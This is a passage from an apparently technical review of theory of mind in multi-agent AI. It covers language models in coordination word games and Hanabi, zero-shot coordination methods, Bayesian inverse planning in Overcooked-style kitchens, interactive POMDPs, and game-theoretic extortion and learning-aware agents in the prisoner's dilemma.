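When only one player knew its partner's occupation, the failures came mostly from that player, who treated private knowledge as shared. The tailor would choose "fabric" or "stitches", as though the surgeon knew its partner was a tailor. In one case the model wrote that the surgeon did know, although its prompt had said the opposite. When neither player knew, the most common mistake was to assume that one's own associations would occur to everyone. A model playing a carpenter chose "sawdust" because its unknown partner might use the same logic. Its partner was a pianist, who would have reached "crescendo" by that logic because it started from different information.

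Some models correctly tracked what both players knew but still failed to agree on a choice, another case of good literal theory of mind without functional theory of mind.

### What happens when a model has to explain itself

The three prompts were instructions to give a word with no explanation, to reason step by step, or to reason about what each player knew about the other. Asking for explicit reasoning tended to reduce accidental matches, in which both copies chose the same word but not the expected one. It sometimes increased expected matches, but only the most capable models used the extra reasoning to coordinate reliably. Weaker models often made claims about their partner's knowledge that contradicted the prompt.

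A plausible explanation is that two copies of a weak model share habits, such as favoring certain words, that sometimes lead them to the same choice. Reasoning about the partner disrupts these habits, and faulty reasoning is not a reliable way to reach the same choice. If so, a weak model that began to reason about its partner unprompted might coordinate less well with its own copies than one that never did. Rocca and colleagues did not test this, because every prompt in their study stated who knew what, which is a strong cue to reason about the partner.

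The study found some evidence that models reason about their partner's mind without being asked to, as they usually did so in the two harder conditions when told only to think step by step. Gemini 3.1 Pro also did almost perfectly in the first two conditions when the prompt asked only for a word, though it can reason before it responds and may have done so here. When neither player knew the other's profession, even Gemini struggled until the prompt told it to consider the other player's knowledge. It could evidently make the necessary inference but did not reliably do so unprompted.

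### How much the word task can show

Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the scenarios, judged the models' reasoning and achieved the highest score. Its judgement did not affect the matching scores, which only required checking whether two words were the same. But the expected words may be ones that Gemini is more likely than other models to choose. Gemini alone classified the errors, and Rocca and colleagues did not measure its agreement with human judges.

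Some of the expected words are debatable. "Bicycle" is the odd one out among the tailor's and surgeon's words, but "stitches" also stands out because it is the only word related to two of the others. The surgeon might guess from "fabric" and "stitches" that its partner is a tailor. Rocca and colleagues describe the rules about who knows what as common knowledge, but the prompts state only a few levels of that knowledge. In the second condition, nobody tells the surgeon whether the tailor knows of the surgeon's ignorance.

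Two agents could also win every game without considering each other at all if both always chose the word that comes first alphabetically. Shuffling the lists would not affect this rule. In six of the ten scenarios, that word is also the expected answer for players who know nothing about each other, so the rule would beat most of the models even on that measure. A match reached this way would normally count as accidental, but the alphabetically first word would be a good focal point if both players expected each other to choose it.

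The samples were also small, with ten games for each combination of model, condition and prompt. Two of the ten scenarios pair a tailor with a surgeon and use nearly the same words. Ten of the 14 models came from Google and the other four were small or dated, so the conclusion that only frontier models succeed depends largely on one model. Each model played only with a copy of itself. No people took the test, so it is unknown whether "near 100%" is better than human performance.

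### People and models looking for the same answer

Aharon and colleagues' experiments fill part of that gap. They gave language models multiple-choice questions that about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham had answered in an earlier study. The instructions were either to pick an answer, to guess what another participant would pick, or to coordinate with that participant. If *m*ⱼ of *n* players choose answer *j*, the probability that two randomly chosen players agree is

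[*m*₁(*m*₁ − 1) + *m*₂(*m*₂ − 1) + …] / [*n*(*n* − 1)]

When told only to pick an option, a mixed group of seven open models agreed with one another more often than people did. The instruction did not mention a partner, so this agreement does not require social reasoning. It could come from similar training and a shared tendency to choose certain positions or patterns. The models' advantage shrank when the task was to guess or coordinate. They remained competitive with people on the Amsterdam questions, but people did clearly better on the Nottingham questions, where the obvious answer often depended on culture.

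More reasoning did not help here either. At higher reasoning settings, GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, wrote longer justifications and often chose the first option in the list, which was not the same for everyone because the order was random. Telling the models to choose whatever was most salient to humans made little difference, but telling them to choose the most culturally relevant option brought them up to the human level or above. As with the reminders that helped models predict characters in stories, the useful prompt included the specific thing to look for.

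### Reading a hint in Hanabi

Agents that meet repeatedly can develop conventions that convey information their messages leave out. Researchers often study this with Hanabi, a cooperative game in which players cannot see their own cards. The deck has five colours, with cards numbered 1 to 5 in each. Players build one stack per colour in ascending order and score a point for each card, up to 25. On each turn a player can play a card, discard one, or use one of a limited supply of tokens to give a hint. A hint identifies all the cards of one colour or number in a partner's hand. A third wrong play ends the game, and under strict scoring the team then gets zero.

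Suppose that earlier hints have told a player that one of its cards is red or blue and numbered 2 to 5. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack 3, so only a red 2 or a blue 4 would fit. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) gives an example in which the cards in view leave eight equally likely possibilities, three of which would fit. If the player takes the hints literally, it should expect playing the card to fail five times in eight. But the player can also ask why its partner used a token on this card. If the partner wanted the player to play it, the chance of success is much higher.

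Fukushima and colleagues calculated the risk of failure for 9,017 plays by people in two-player games, based only on the literal content of the hints. The plays failed 26 percentage points less often than this predicted. The card that looked safest on a literal reading would have failed 15.6% of the time, compared with 5.3% for the cards people played.

This "convention gap" shows that the partner's choice of hint carried extra information, but not how the player used it. Even a player who thoughtlessly played every hinted card would fail less often with a partner who hinted only at playable cards. The players also came from an online community that publishes and teaches its conventions, so many may have been applying a rule instead of working out their partner's intention. However, *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), which proposed the game as a test for AI, notes that people do well even when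 they have not agreed on a full set of conventions.

Reading intent into a hint helps only if the partner gave the hint with that intent. Fukushima and colleagues also analysed games between people and three AI partners. With all three, people played cards that, judging by the literal content of the hints, should have failed about 40% of the time. Only 14.4% of their plays failed with the partner that reasoned most fully about intentions, compared with 34.4% with a partner that gave informative hints but did not reason about intent.

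### Why agents trained together fail with strangers

Agents that learn by self-play can develop conventions that nobody else could guess. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) gives the example of a pair for whom hinting red means "play the second card", whatever colour that card is. The rule works as well as any other for agents that learned it together, but another pair may have chosen blue for the same purpose. Agents from the two pairs will then misread each other's hints. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, call such rules "handshakes".

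Other-play, which *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) introduced, changes what agents earn reward for during training. It relies on symmetries, which are ways of relabelling a game that leave it essentially the same. In Hanabi these are the 120 ways of rearranging the five colours, as *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) explains. If *J* is the team's expected score, other-play looks for a pair of strategies π₁ and π₂ that maximises

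the average of *J*(π₁, *φ*(π₂)) over all relabellings *φ*

One player's red may therefore be the other's green, and neither knows how the colours were relabelled. A rule that gives red a special meaning stops earning points, so the agents do not learn it.

In a standard example, two strangers each pull one of ten levers. If they pull the same one, they score 1 point for any of the first nine or 0.9 for the tenth. Agents trained by self-play settle on one of the nine, so two that trained separately match only one time in nine and average 0.11 points. Other-play treats the nine as interchangeable, which leaves the tenth as the only lever an agent can single out. Both agents choose it and score 0.9, so other-play in effect makes agents look for a focal point.

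The method requires somebody to supply the symmetries, which are computationally hard to find. It also leaves some arbitrary conventions in place. The rules "any colour hint means play your newest card" and "any colour hint means play your oldest card" both treat all colours alike, so the relabelling eliminates neither.

Off-belief learning restricts how an agent interprets its partner's past actions. At level 1, the agent learns to read those actions as if the partner had chosen them at random, so it takes hints only literally. It still expects its partner to play sensibly from now on, so it learns to give hints that are useful when taken literally. At level 2, it reads past actions as if a level-1 agent had chosen them. Level-1 agents tend to point at playable cards, so a level-2 agent can infer that a card its partner pointed at is probably playable. At each higher level, the agent reads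 past actions as if an agent one level below had chosen them. Separate training runs all start from the same random partner, so they tend to arrive at the same conventions. Fukushima and colleagues found that the convention gap rose from 1.6 percentage points at level 1 to 21.7 at level 5.

These conventions still differ from human ones. People sometimes hint at one card to tell their partner to play another. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, looked at plays that immediately followed a colour hint about a different card. When people made these plays, they failed 61 percentage points less often than the literal prediction, compared with 14 percentage points for level 5 agents. The agents still scored higher without using this kind of hint, averaging 24.2 points against 18.5 for people.

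### Language models at the Hanabi table

A language model starts with an advantage over an agent trained from scratch, because it has read much of what people have written about games, hints and intentions. *LLM-Hanabi* (Liang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models playing in teams of five. With each hint, the giver stated its reason and predicted how the receiver would interpret the hint, and the receiver stated the reason it inferred. Another model then scored how well these statements agreed. A model's game score correlated at 0.76 with its accuracy in interpreting hints and at 0.58 with its accuracy in predicting the receiver's interpretation.

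Liang and colleagues conclude that reading a partner's intention matters more than predicting how the partner will read one's own. But with 14 models, the 95% confidence interval for the first correlation runs from about 0.4 to 0.9, which includes the second. The correlations might also arise because stronger models do better at everything. The models were prompted to make the statements, so the results concern prompted rather than spontaneous reasoning.

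*Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models, which newer ones have since overtaken. The best of the 17 averaged 15 to 18 points, while experienced people score about 18 to 23. In early trials, models that received no summary of what their partners knew gave hints their partners did not need. When the models had to track this knowledge themselves from turn to turn, instead of receiving deductions from the game software, OpenAI's o3 scored about 1.2 points lower and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 3.7 points lower.

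Mixed teams of language models avoided the collapse typical of agents trained by self-play. Teams of o4-mini averaged 11.3 points, teams of Grok-3-mini averaged 14.9, and mixed teams scored in between. Similar training text may give different models similar expectations about what a hint means. However, Ramesh and colleagues tested only this pair of models.

In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave much stronger models up to two hours each to write and test a program that plays Hanabi. The program then played without further help from the model. The table compares programs by Claude Fable 5.1 with agents trained by reinforcement learning. The "human-trained bots" learned from records of human games, and the "convention bot" follows rules that human players have published. The convention bot scores 21.1 when paired with a copy of itself.

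| Agent | Own copy | Separate run of the same method | Human-trained bots | Convention bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 24.5 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 4.0 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.1 | 23.8 | 19.7 | 5.2 |
| Claude's programs | 20.6 | 19.5 | 19.3 | 14.9 |
| Claude's programs, given the published rules | 21.8 | 20.8 | 18.2 | 20.3 |
| Neural network guided by Claude's programs | 24.3 | 24.0 | 21.0 | 21.7 |

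Ordinary self-play loses 9 points when the partner comes from another training run. Off-belief learning almost removes that loss, but scores hardly any better than self-play with the convention bot. Claude's programs score lower than either method with their own copies but much higher with that bot, even without seeing its rules. They probably benefited from the model's existing knowledge of human conventions, since the study's four main models earned 83% to 89% of the available points when asked to recall them.

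The last row combines the two approaches. A neural network learned by self-play and was also rewarded for choosing the same actions as one of Claude's programs, which had the published rules. The network played better with the convention bot than the bot plays with itself. A written description of a convention can therefore spare agents much of the work of modelling each other.

Chirra and colleagues told the models to write programs that would work with unfamiliar partners, but not how. In the logs, Claude invented alternative partners to test its program against, a form of social reasoning nobody had specifically requested, although the goal mentioned partners. In a version of Overcooked, the researchers changed the goal to scoring as highly as possible with an identical copy, and kept whichever program did best at that. The programs written by more capable models then scored higher with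 their own copies, but their scores also dropped more when they were paired with programs from other runs. Greater ability made the agents better at whichever kind of coordination they were aiming for, but did not by itself lead them to prepare for unfamiliar partners.

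## Inferring a partner's intentions from its actions

An agent can't rely on conventions its partner may never have learned, but it can still infer the partner's likely intentions from its actions. If the partner carries a tomato towards the chopping board in a shared kitchen, it probably intends to chop the tomato, so the agent can fetch a plate.

### From moves to goals

Planning starts from a goal and works out which actions would achieve it. Inverse planning runs this calculation backwards. The observer assumes that its partner acts roughly rationally, works out what the partner would probably do under each possible goal, and then favours the goals that best fit what the partner did. Bayes' rule gives the probabilities:

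P(*g* | *a*, *s*) ∝ P(*a* | *g*, *s*) × P(*g*)

Here *g* is a possible goal, *a* is the action the observer saw and *s* is the situation. P(*g*) is the probability of the goal before the action, and ∝ means "is proportional to", so the observer rescales the results to add up to 1. The usual formula for the partner's behaviour is

P(*a* | *g*, *s*) ∝ exp(*β* × *Q*(*s*, *a*))

where *Q* measures how well the action serves goal *g*, and *β* how reliably the partner pursues its goal. If *β* is 0, the partner acts at random and its actions reveal nothing. If *β* is very large, the partner almost always takes the best action, so a single step in the wrong direction nearly rules a goal out.

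Suppose a partner is equally likely to intend to chop a tomato or fetch a plate. A step towards the chopping board has probability 0.8 if it intends to chop and 0.3 if it intends to fetch a plate. After one such step, the probability that it intends to chop is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.3), or 0.73. After two, it is 0.64/(0.64 + 0.09), or 0.88. If the partner then steps towards the plates, which has probability 0.2 if it intends to chop and 0.7 if it intends to fetch a plate, the probability that it intends to chop drops to 0.67.

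### Two agents that give way to each other

Suppose two identical agents both reason like this, and each leaves a task once it judges that its partner is more likely than not to be doing it. Both start by stepping towards the chopping board. Each sees the other's step, estimates a 0.73 probability that its partner will chop, and turns towards the plates. Each then sees the other turn away and lowers its estimate to 0.43, so both go back towards the board. That step raises their estimates to 0.67, and both leave again without having chopped the tomato.

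Like identical agents in the choosing game, these two change course together and need something that differs between them.

In *Improving Multi-Agent Cooperation using Theory of Mind* (Lim, Tio and Ong, 2020), agents drop a task if their partner seems to be pursuing the same one and is closer to it. If both are equally close, neither drops it, so they waste effort but the task gets done. In a cooking game with 111 participants, people scored 122 points more with such an agent than with one that planned well but ignored its partner (95% confidence interval 70 to 174). A dish served immediately was worth 150 points.

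In pairs of artificial agents, replacing an ordinary planner with an agent that inferred intentions added 27 points when the partner was an ordinary planner and 61 when the partner also inferred intentions. The second gain was larger, presumably because the distance rule kept the two agents from giving way at the same time. However, the ordinary planner ignored its partner, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of inferring intentions from that of noticing which agent was closer.

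### Bayesian Delegation

Bayesian Delegation is the best-known version of this approach to dividing labour without communication. *Too Many Cooks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) tested it in kitchens modelled on Overcooked, and researchers still use it as a baseline. For example, *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) compares it with a robot that acts to draw out a person's goal instead of only watching for it.

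A Bayesian Delegation agent assigns a probability to each possible way of allocating all the agents to tasks. With two agents and two tasks there are four allocations, two in which the agents split the tasks and two in which they share one. Before anyone moves, the agent gives higher probability to allocations that would get the tasks done quickly. It then updates these probabilities using only what everyone can see, ignoring its own private intention, so agents that have watched the same moves tend to settle on the same allocation.

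At each step, the agent picks the most probable allocation of tasks and plans its own part. If its partner has a different task, it plans a route around the partner. If they share a task, it plans for both of them, as a central planner would, and carries out its own share of that plan. This lets agents pass a tomato across a counter that neither can cross.

Wu and colleagues compared the method with four simpler ones in nine combinations of kitchen and recipe, with 20 runs of each and a limit of 100 steps. All the agents in a team used the same method. A "reversal" is an action that undoes the previous one, such as stepping right just after stepping left.

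| Method | Difference from Bayesian Delegation | Steps, two agents | Steps, three agents | Reversals, two agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Delegation | – | 35.3 | 34.5 | 1.0 |
| Fixed Beliefs | Does not learn from others' actions | 37.6 | 41.3 | 2.6 |
| Uniform Priors | Starts with all allocations equally likely | 50.4 | 56.8 | 5.3 |
| Divide and Conquer | Never shares a task | 71.6 | 67.2 | 13.1 |
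| Greedy | Ignores what others are doing | 71.1 | 75.9 | 17.2 |

Reversals are a sign that agents are giving way to each other at the same time. An earlier version of the paper, *Too many cooks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020), illustrates them with two agents that repeatedly step left and right in unison and never get past each other.

The comparison with Fixed Beliefs isolates what agents gain by inferring intentions from actions. With two agents the gain was 2.3 steps, hardly more than its standard error of about 2.1 (calculated from the published errors). With three agents it was 6.8 steps, a clearer effect. The gain from sensible starting beliefs was larger, at 15 steps for two agents and 22 for three. Much of the method's success therefore comes from agents working out, before anyone has moved, what an efficient team would do.

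Learning from a partner's actions mattered most when the steps of a recipe could be done in several orders and neither agent could finish it alone. To make a salad, for example, the agents can combine the tomato and lettuce before plating them or put either one on the plate first. Agents that did not learn often got stuck, one holding a plate and the other holding lettuce, each waiting for the other to put its object down.

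Bayesian Delegation also helped agents of other types. A Greedy agent paired with it finished in 58.9 steps, compared with 71.1 for two Greedy agents. But Wang and colleagues report that, averaged over all types of partner, Bayesian Delegation took 48.3 steps, nearly the same as Uniform Priors (48.8) and Fixed Beliefs (50.0).

### Partners who know different things

Bayesian Delegation infers goals but assumes that everyone can see the whole kitchen, so it can't represent a partner that doesn't know the pot is full. Pitliya, Çatal and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference*, built agents that already know their partner's goals but keep their own beliefs about the world separate from what they think the partner believes. These agents use active inference, a theory in which agents choose actions both to get what they prefer and to reduce their uncertainty.

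In one test, two agents on a three-by-three grid both know of an apple in one corner and start equally far from it. Without theory of mind, both go for that apple and only one eats. When one agent can model the other, it expects its partner to take the known apple, so it searches elsewhere and finds another apple. In a second test, the agents have to swap corners. Without theory of mind, they collide in the centre and get stuck, while an agent with theory of mind goes round.

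These are demonstrations, without statistics over repeated runs, and only one agent in each had theory of mind. If both agents had expected the other to take the only known apple, both would have gone elsewhere and left it uneaten, at least at first. Pitliya and colleagues suggest testing several agents with theory of mind together in future.

*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011; first published in 2005) sets out a more general framework, the interactive POMDP. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, describes an agent that cannot see the state of the world directly. The agent keeps a probability for each possible state, updates these probabilities after every observation, and chooses the action with the best expected long-run reward. In an interactive POMDP, the agent is also uncertain about what the other agents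 are like, so its beliefs include models of them. These models may be "intentional", describing an agent with beliefs and preferences, or "subintentional", describing something like a simple machine that follows a script.

In Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's example, a tiger waits behind one of two doors and a prize behind the other. An agent gains 10 points for opening the prize door, loses 100 for opening the tiger's door and loses 1 for listening. When it listens, it hears a growl that seems to come from the correct side 85% of the time. An agent playing alone that hears two growls from the left can be 97% sure that the tiger is there. But the tiger is placed at random again whenever a door is opened, so if a partner opened one between the growls, only the second growl counts and the probability is 85%. With one move left, opening a door is worthwhile only if the agent is more than 90% sure that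 the prize is behind it. The agent therefore has to judge whether its partner has opened a door, which depends on what the partner heard.

### The cost of models inside models

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi keep the models from nesting endlessly by setting a maximum level, which corresponds to an order of reasoning. If the agent considers *M* models at each level, reasoning at level *l* means solving on the order of *M*ˡ ordinary POMDPs, each of which is already hard. With ten models per level, that is about 10 POMDPs at level 1 and 1,000 at level 3.

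The computation required also grows with the number of agents. If every agent has five possible actions, two agents have 25 combinations of actions, five have 3,125 and ten have nearly 10 million. *Individual Planning in Agent Populations* (2015) notes that the memory needed grows exponentially with the number of agents, and that an earlier method could handle five agents in total on problems with no special structure to exploit.

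Approximations reduce the computation needed to model a partner, but they have limits. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2014) tracks a random sample of the possible models instead of all of them, but the total sample still grows exponentially with the level of nesting. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) reduces computation by assuming that everyone can see the whole environment, which removes the hidden information that often makes a model of the partner useful. Wu and colleagues expect that larger groups will need methods that are less flexible, such as hierarchies, norms and conventions.

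### A learned summary of the partner

An agent can avoid much of this calculation by learning to guess its result. The method introduced in *TOM2VEC* (Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues, October 2026) gives a language model a compact numerical summary of what its partner is probably thinking. During training, two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, play together. As one copy writes out its reasoning, the method takes ten vectors (lists of numbers) from its internal activity, and the other copy learns to predict them from what it can see. After training, the model produces ten such vectors before each decision and uses them as it reasons and acts.

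Sivakumaran and colleagues ran 30 games in each of three Overcooked kitchens. The last row below shows the model's scores when it was given its partner's actual next action and intention.

| Version of the model | Average Overcooked score |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 94.7 |
| Prompted to consider its partner | 96.4 |
| Trained to describe its partner's reasoning in words | 97.6 |
| ToM2Vec | 106.7 |
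| Told its partner's plan | 117.7 |

ToM2Vec produced about half the improvement that knowing the partner's plan did, and the prompt produced very little of it. The benefit carried over to partners that the model had not trained with. When paired with the much stronger GPT-5.4, the trained model scored 17 points more on average than the untrained model. In six-party negotiations, the share that ended in a deal rose from 62% to 71%, but with 100 negotiations this could be chance (*p* = 0.078).

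Further tests suggest that the vectors contain information about the partner. When asked what the partner thought the model was trying to do, ToM2Vec chose correctly among six options 52.3% of the time, compared with 41.7% for the untrained model. In another test, the partner started midway between the onions and the plates. As it moved towards one of them, the vectors led the model to assign a higher probability to reasoning about that destination. Inverse planning predicts this pattern, although nobody had programmed Bayes' rule into the model.

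The ten vectors added 1.15 seconds to a response that already took 11.5 seconds. This extra time is fixed, while explicit nested calculation takes longer with every level.

### Reasoning that is always on

Bayesian Delegation and ToM2Vec model the partner at every step, whether or not doing so matters, so they are useful for studying social reasoning that an agent cannot switch off. They provide little evidence about whether an agent would start such reasoning by itself, because their designers built or trained it in.

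Suppose modelling the partner takes an amount of computation *c* per decision and is useful in a fraction *r* of decisions. An agent that always models its partner wastes (1 − *r*)*c* per decision on average, so first checking whether the partner matters saves computation only if the check uses less than that. If the partner matters in one decision out of five, a reliable check saves computation if it uses less than 80% of what modelling uses. A learned summary that takes little computation leaves little to save, so running it for every decision is reasonable. With deeply nested models the saving could be large, and an agent that ran them for every decision might respond too late to be useful.

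*Satisficing Mentalizing* (2019) similarly argues for artificial systems that use good-enough models of other minds, judged by both their accuracy and the computation they require. More modelling can also make decisions worse. *An active inference model of collective intelligence* (2021) gives agents an adjustable strength of theory of mind and concludes that no setting is best in every situation. Agents discard useful evidence from their partner when the setting is too low and fit their beliefs too closely to that partner when it is too high.

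### Partners that break the assumption

Inverse planning assumes that the partner is pursuing one of the listed goals in a sensible way, and its inferences can be wrong when that assumption fails. Suppose the partner in the earlier example wants a plate but mistakenly thinks the plates are next to the chopping board. After the partner takes two steps in that direction, the agent is 88% sure that the partner will chop the tomato, so it leaves the chopping to the partner. The agent could avoid this mistake by considering false beliefs as well as goals, but with two goals and two possible beliefs, it would already have four explanations to compare.

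A partner that follows a script can look purposeful for a long time. If a machine brings an onion to the pot every 20 steps, an agent may infer that the machine intends to fill the pot. The agent's predictions are correct until the pot is full, when it expects the machine to stop but the machine brings another onion. An interactive POMDP can represent such a partner if the designer includes subintentional models. The Greedy agents in Wu and colleagues' kitchens also followed a simple rule, but they took efficient routes to real tasks, so they were not a severe test of the assumption that a partner acts on intentions.

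A partner can also exploit this inference. If it takes two steps towards the chopping board just to mislead the agent, the agent's estimate that it is heading there rises to 0.88. When the partner then turns for the plates, the estimate falls to 0.67 after one step and 0.37 after two, so after the first step the agent still expects it to go to the chopping board. To anticipate the deception, the agent would need to consider that its partner is modelling it, which adds another level of nesting.

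Language models seem to assume that people are rational even without an explicit formula for rationality. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, compared models' predictions with a large dataset of human decisions and found that the models expected people to choose more rationally than they did. But when the models inferred what someone wanted from that person's choices, their inferences closely matched those made by people. People also tend to assume that others are rational, so a model can resemble a human observer and still misjudge what humans will do. The study tested models of the GPT-4o generation, and newer ones may differ.

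### Intentions that are not there

The calculation fails most clearly when the partner has no goal. Suppose a faulty robot takes 20 random steps, ten towards the chopping board and ten towards the plates. An agent that considers only the two goals in the example assigns a 94% probability to the robot fetching a plate, because moving in both directions is slightly more typical of a plate-fetcher than of a chopper. Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the listed explanations, which don't include "no goal". If the agent then leaves the plates to the robot, the soup isn't served.

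Agents that reason more deeply about a partner can become suspicious of actions that have no intention behind them. In *Between prudence and paranoia*, Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2023) simulated repeated ultimatum games, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and both get nothing if the other refuses. When agents that reasoned at a high order met very simple partners that played at random, their behaviour resembled paranoia. For instance, a random refusal can look like a tactic for getting a better offer later. They found that deep reasoning produced reasonable scepticism when its depth suited the partner, but reasoning too deeply made agents lose trust and reward.

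In a later article, Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2024) report that overly cautious agents also came to believe that a guileless partner was trying to trick them, and did worse as a result. The agents could model other minds well, but they applied strategic reasoning to behaviour that was not strategic. This evidence comes only from simulations in which the researchers set the depth of reasoning. It is still relevant to spontaneous social reasoning, because an agent that cannot suppress such reasoning will apply it to partners that do not warrant it.

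A designer can reduce the risk by giving the agent more possible explanations for its partner's actions. *Language Models as Informative Goal Priors in a Bayesian Theory of Mind* points out that Bayesian models usually rely on a short list of goals fixed in advance, so they don't explain how people infer goals spontaneously in richer settings. The paper uses language models to suggest which goals are plausible in a given context, though adding goals to the list does not help if the partner has no goal.

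The agent also needs to consider a third explanation, that its partner is moving at random and takes each direction with probability 0.5. If the three explanations start out equally likely, the faulty robot's 20 steps make random movement 84% probable. But adding this explanation makes the agent slower to recognise a real intention. When a partner that means to chop has taken two steps towards the chopping board, the agent is 65% sure that it means to chop, instead of 88%.

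## Cooperation and exploitation when interests conflict

An agent that correctly infers its partner's intentions can help the partner or exploit it. In the soup kitchen, both agents want the soup served, so accurate inferences usually benefit both. In a cooperation problem, each agent can gain in ways that leave the other worse off, and modelling the partner may make either cooperation or exploitation more likely.

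### From modelling to cooperation

It is tempting to expect agents that understand each other to cooperate. The argument goes like this:

1. Each agent can predict what its partner will do.
2. Both agents earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.
3. Each agent knows that 1 and 2 are true of its partner as well.
4. Therefore, both agents will cooperate.

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the first three statements can be true while the conclusion is false. Mutual cooperation is better for both agents than mutual defection, but neither agent can choose between those outcomes because each controls only its own action. Whichever move an agent predicts, it earns more by defecting (5 points instead of 3 if the other cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if the other defects). Two agents can therefore predict each other perfectly and both defect.

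The argument needs another premise, such as that each agent cares about its partner's points. Suppose an agent values each of its partner's points *w* times as much as one of its own. If the partner cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 + 3*w* and defecting is worth 5, so the agent should cooperate when *w* is at least two-thirds. If the partner defects, the agent should cooperate when *w* is at least one quarter. An agent can use theory of mind to infer what its partner wants, but this does not determine *w*.

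The agent's choice may also influence its partner's. It normally cannot do so in a single simultaneous round, except possibly in the "twin prisoner's dilemma", where the partner is an exact copy of the agent. It often does in repeated play, because the partner sees each move before making its next one. Suppose another round follows with probability *δ*, and the partner cooperates until the agent defects and then defects forever. Cooperating throughout earns 3/(1 − *δ*) points on average, and defecting throughout earns 5 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*). Cooperation is at least as good when *δ* is one half or more. When *δ* is 0.8, for example, cooperating earns 15 points on average and defecting earns 9.

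An agent can also use accurate predictions to exploit its partner. If the partner retaliates only after two defections in a row, an agent that knows this can alternate between defecting and cooperating. It then averages 4 points a round, more than it would get from mutual cooperation, while its partner averages 1.5. A partner that foresees this has a reason to punish the first defection to deter the next, even if it loses some points by doing so. Reciprocity, exploitation and deterrence all depend on predicting how the other agent will react, so the ability to predict does not by itself determine which of them occurs.

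### Extortion

In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered a particularly effective form of exploitation. As *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* explains, they proved that a player who looks only at the previous round can enforce a linear relationship between the two players' payoffs in an endlessly repeated prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs used here, an extortionate strategy enforces

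*s*₁ − 1 = *χ*(*s*₂ − 1)

where *s*₁ is the extortioner's average payoff, *s*₂ is its partner's, and 1 is what each gets from mutual defection. The extortion factor *χ* is the number of points the extortioner gains for each point its partner gains. When *χ* is 1, the strategy is equivalent to tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, as *The evolutionary extortion game of multiple groups in hypernetworks* notes.

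The following strategy has an extortion factor of 3.

| What happened in the last round | Probability that the extortioner cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 (85%) |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 1/2 (50%) |
| Only the partner cooperated | 7/26 (27%) |
| Both defected | 0 |

Against a partner that always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in 7 out of 11 rounds on average. The partner averages 21/11, or 1.91 points, and the extortioner averages 3.73. If the partner always defects, both average 1 point. The partner therefore does best by always cooperating, although the extortioner takes most of the benefit. Two such extortioners playing each other end up defecting permanently, because neither ever cooperates after both have defected.

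A partner that refuses to cooperate gives up 0.91 points a round but lowers the extortioner's score by 2.73. Refusing could be worthwhile if the extortioner might change its behaviour, but is pointless if the extortioner is a fixed program. Whether to yield therefore depends on what kind of opponent the partner thinks it has. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* describes experiments in which people played computer programs. Extortion earned more than generosity when the game was long and people knew that their opponent was a computer. Perhaps people are more willing to punish an opponent that they think might be a person.

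### Learning that anticipates learning

Reinforcement learning changes an agent's policy over many games, so a partner can influence what the agent learns as well as its next move. Jakob Foerster and colleagues built this into a learning method in 2018. Let *θ*₁ and *θ*₂ be the numbers that define two agents' policies, and *V*₁(*θ*₁, *θ*₂) the first agent's expected reward. An ordinary learner adjusts *θ*₁ to increase *V*₁ as if *θ*₂ were fixed. A learning-aware agent instead tries to increase

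*V*₁(*θ*₁, *θ*₂ + Δ*θ*₂)

where Δ*θ*₂ is the change it expects from its partner's next learning step. That change depends partly on *θ*₁, so the agent can favour behaviour that will lead its partner to learn to cooperate.

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, point out that this method requires rigid assumptions about how the partner learns. It is also inconsistent when both agents use it, because each treats the other as an ordinary learner. Later methods avoid calculating Δ*θ*₂ by letting a slow learner observe many updates by a fast one, but someone must assign the two roles. Weis and colleagues tested whether cooperation could arise without assigning these roles or making rigid assumptions about how the partner learns.

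### Agents that must work out whom they are playing

The agents were small recurrent neural networks, which process a history one step at a time. They played a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each agent gained 1 point if both cooperated and nothing if both defected. If only one defected, it gained 2 points and the other lost 1.

During training, each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy. A fixed strategy consisted of five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible result of the previous round. The agent could tell which kind of partner it had only from the partner's moves.

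Weis and colleagues used two training methods. The first was a standard form of reinforcement learning, and the second trained a network to predict everything that happens in a game, including its own moves. The agent used these predictions to simulate the next 15 rounds and favoured moves that led to higher rewards. With both methods, learning agents came to cooperate with each other, on average over ten runs.

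To find out why, Weis and colleagues reproduced the process one step at a time.

1. They trained an agent only against fixed strategies. It learned to identify its partner's strategy during a game and switch to the best response. The network itself did not change during the game, but its choices changed as the history grew.
2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one, drawing it into cooperating on unequal terms. The extorting agent's average reward was about 0.9 with the predictive method and 1.25 with the standard one.
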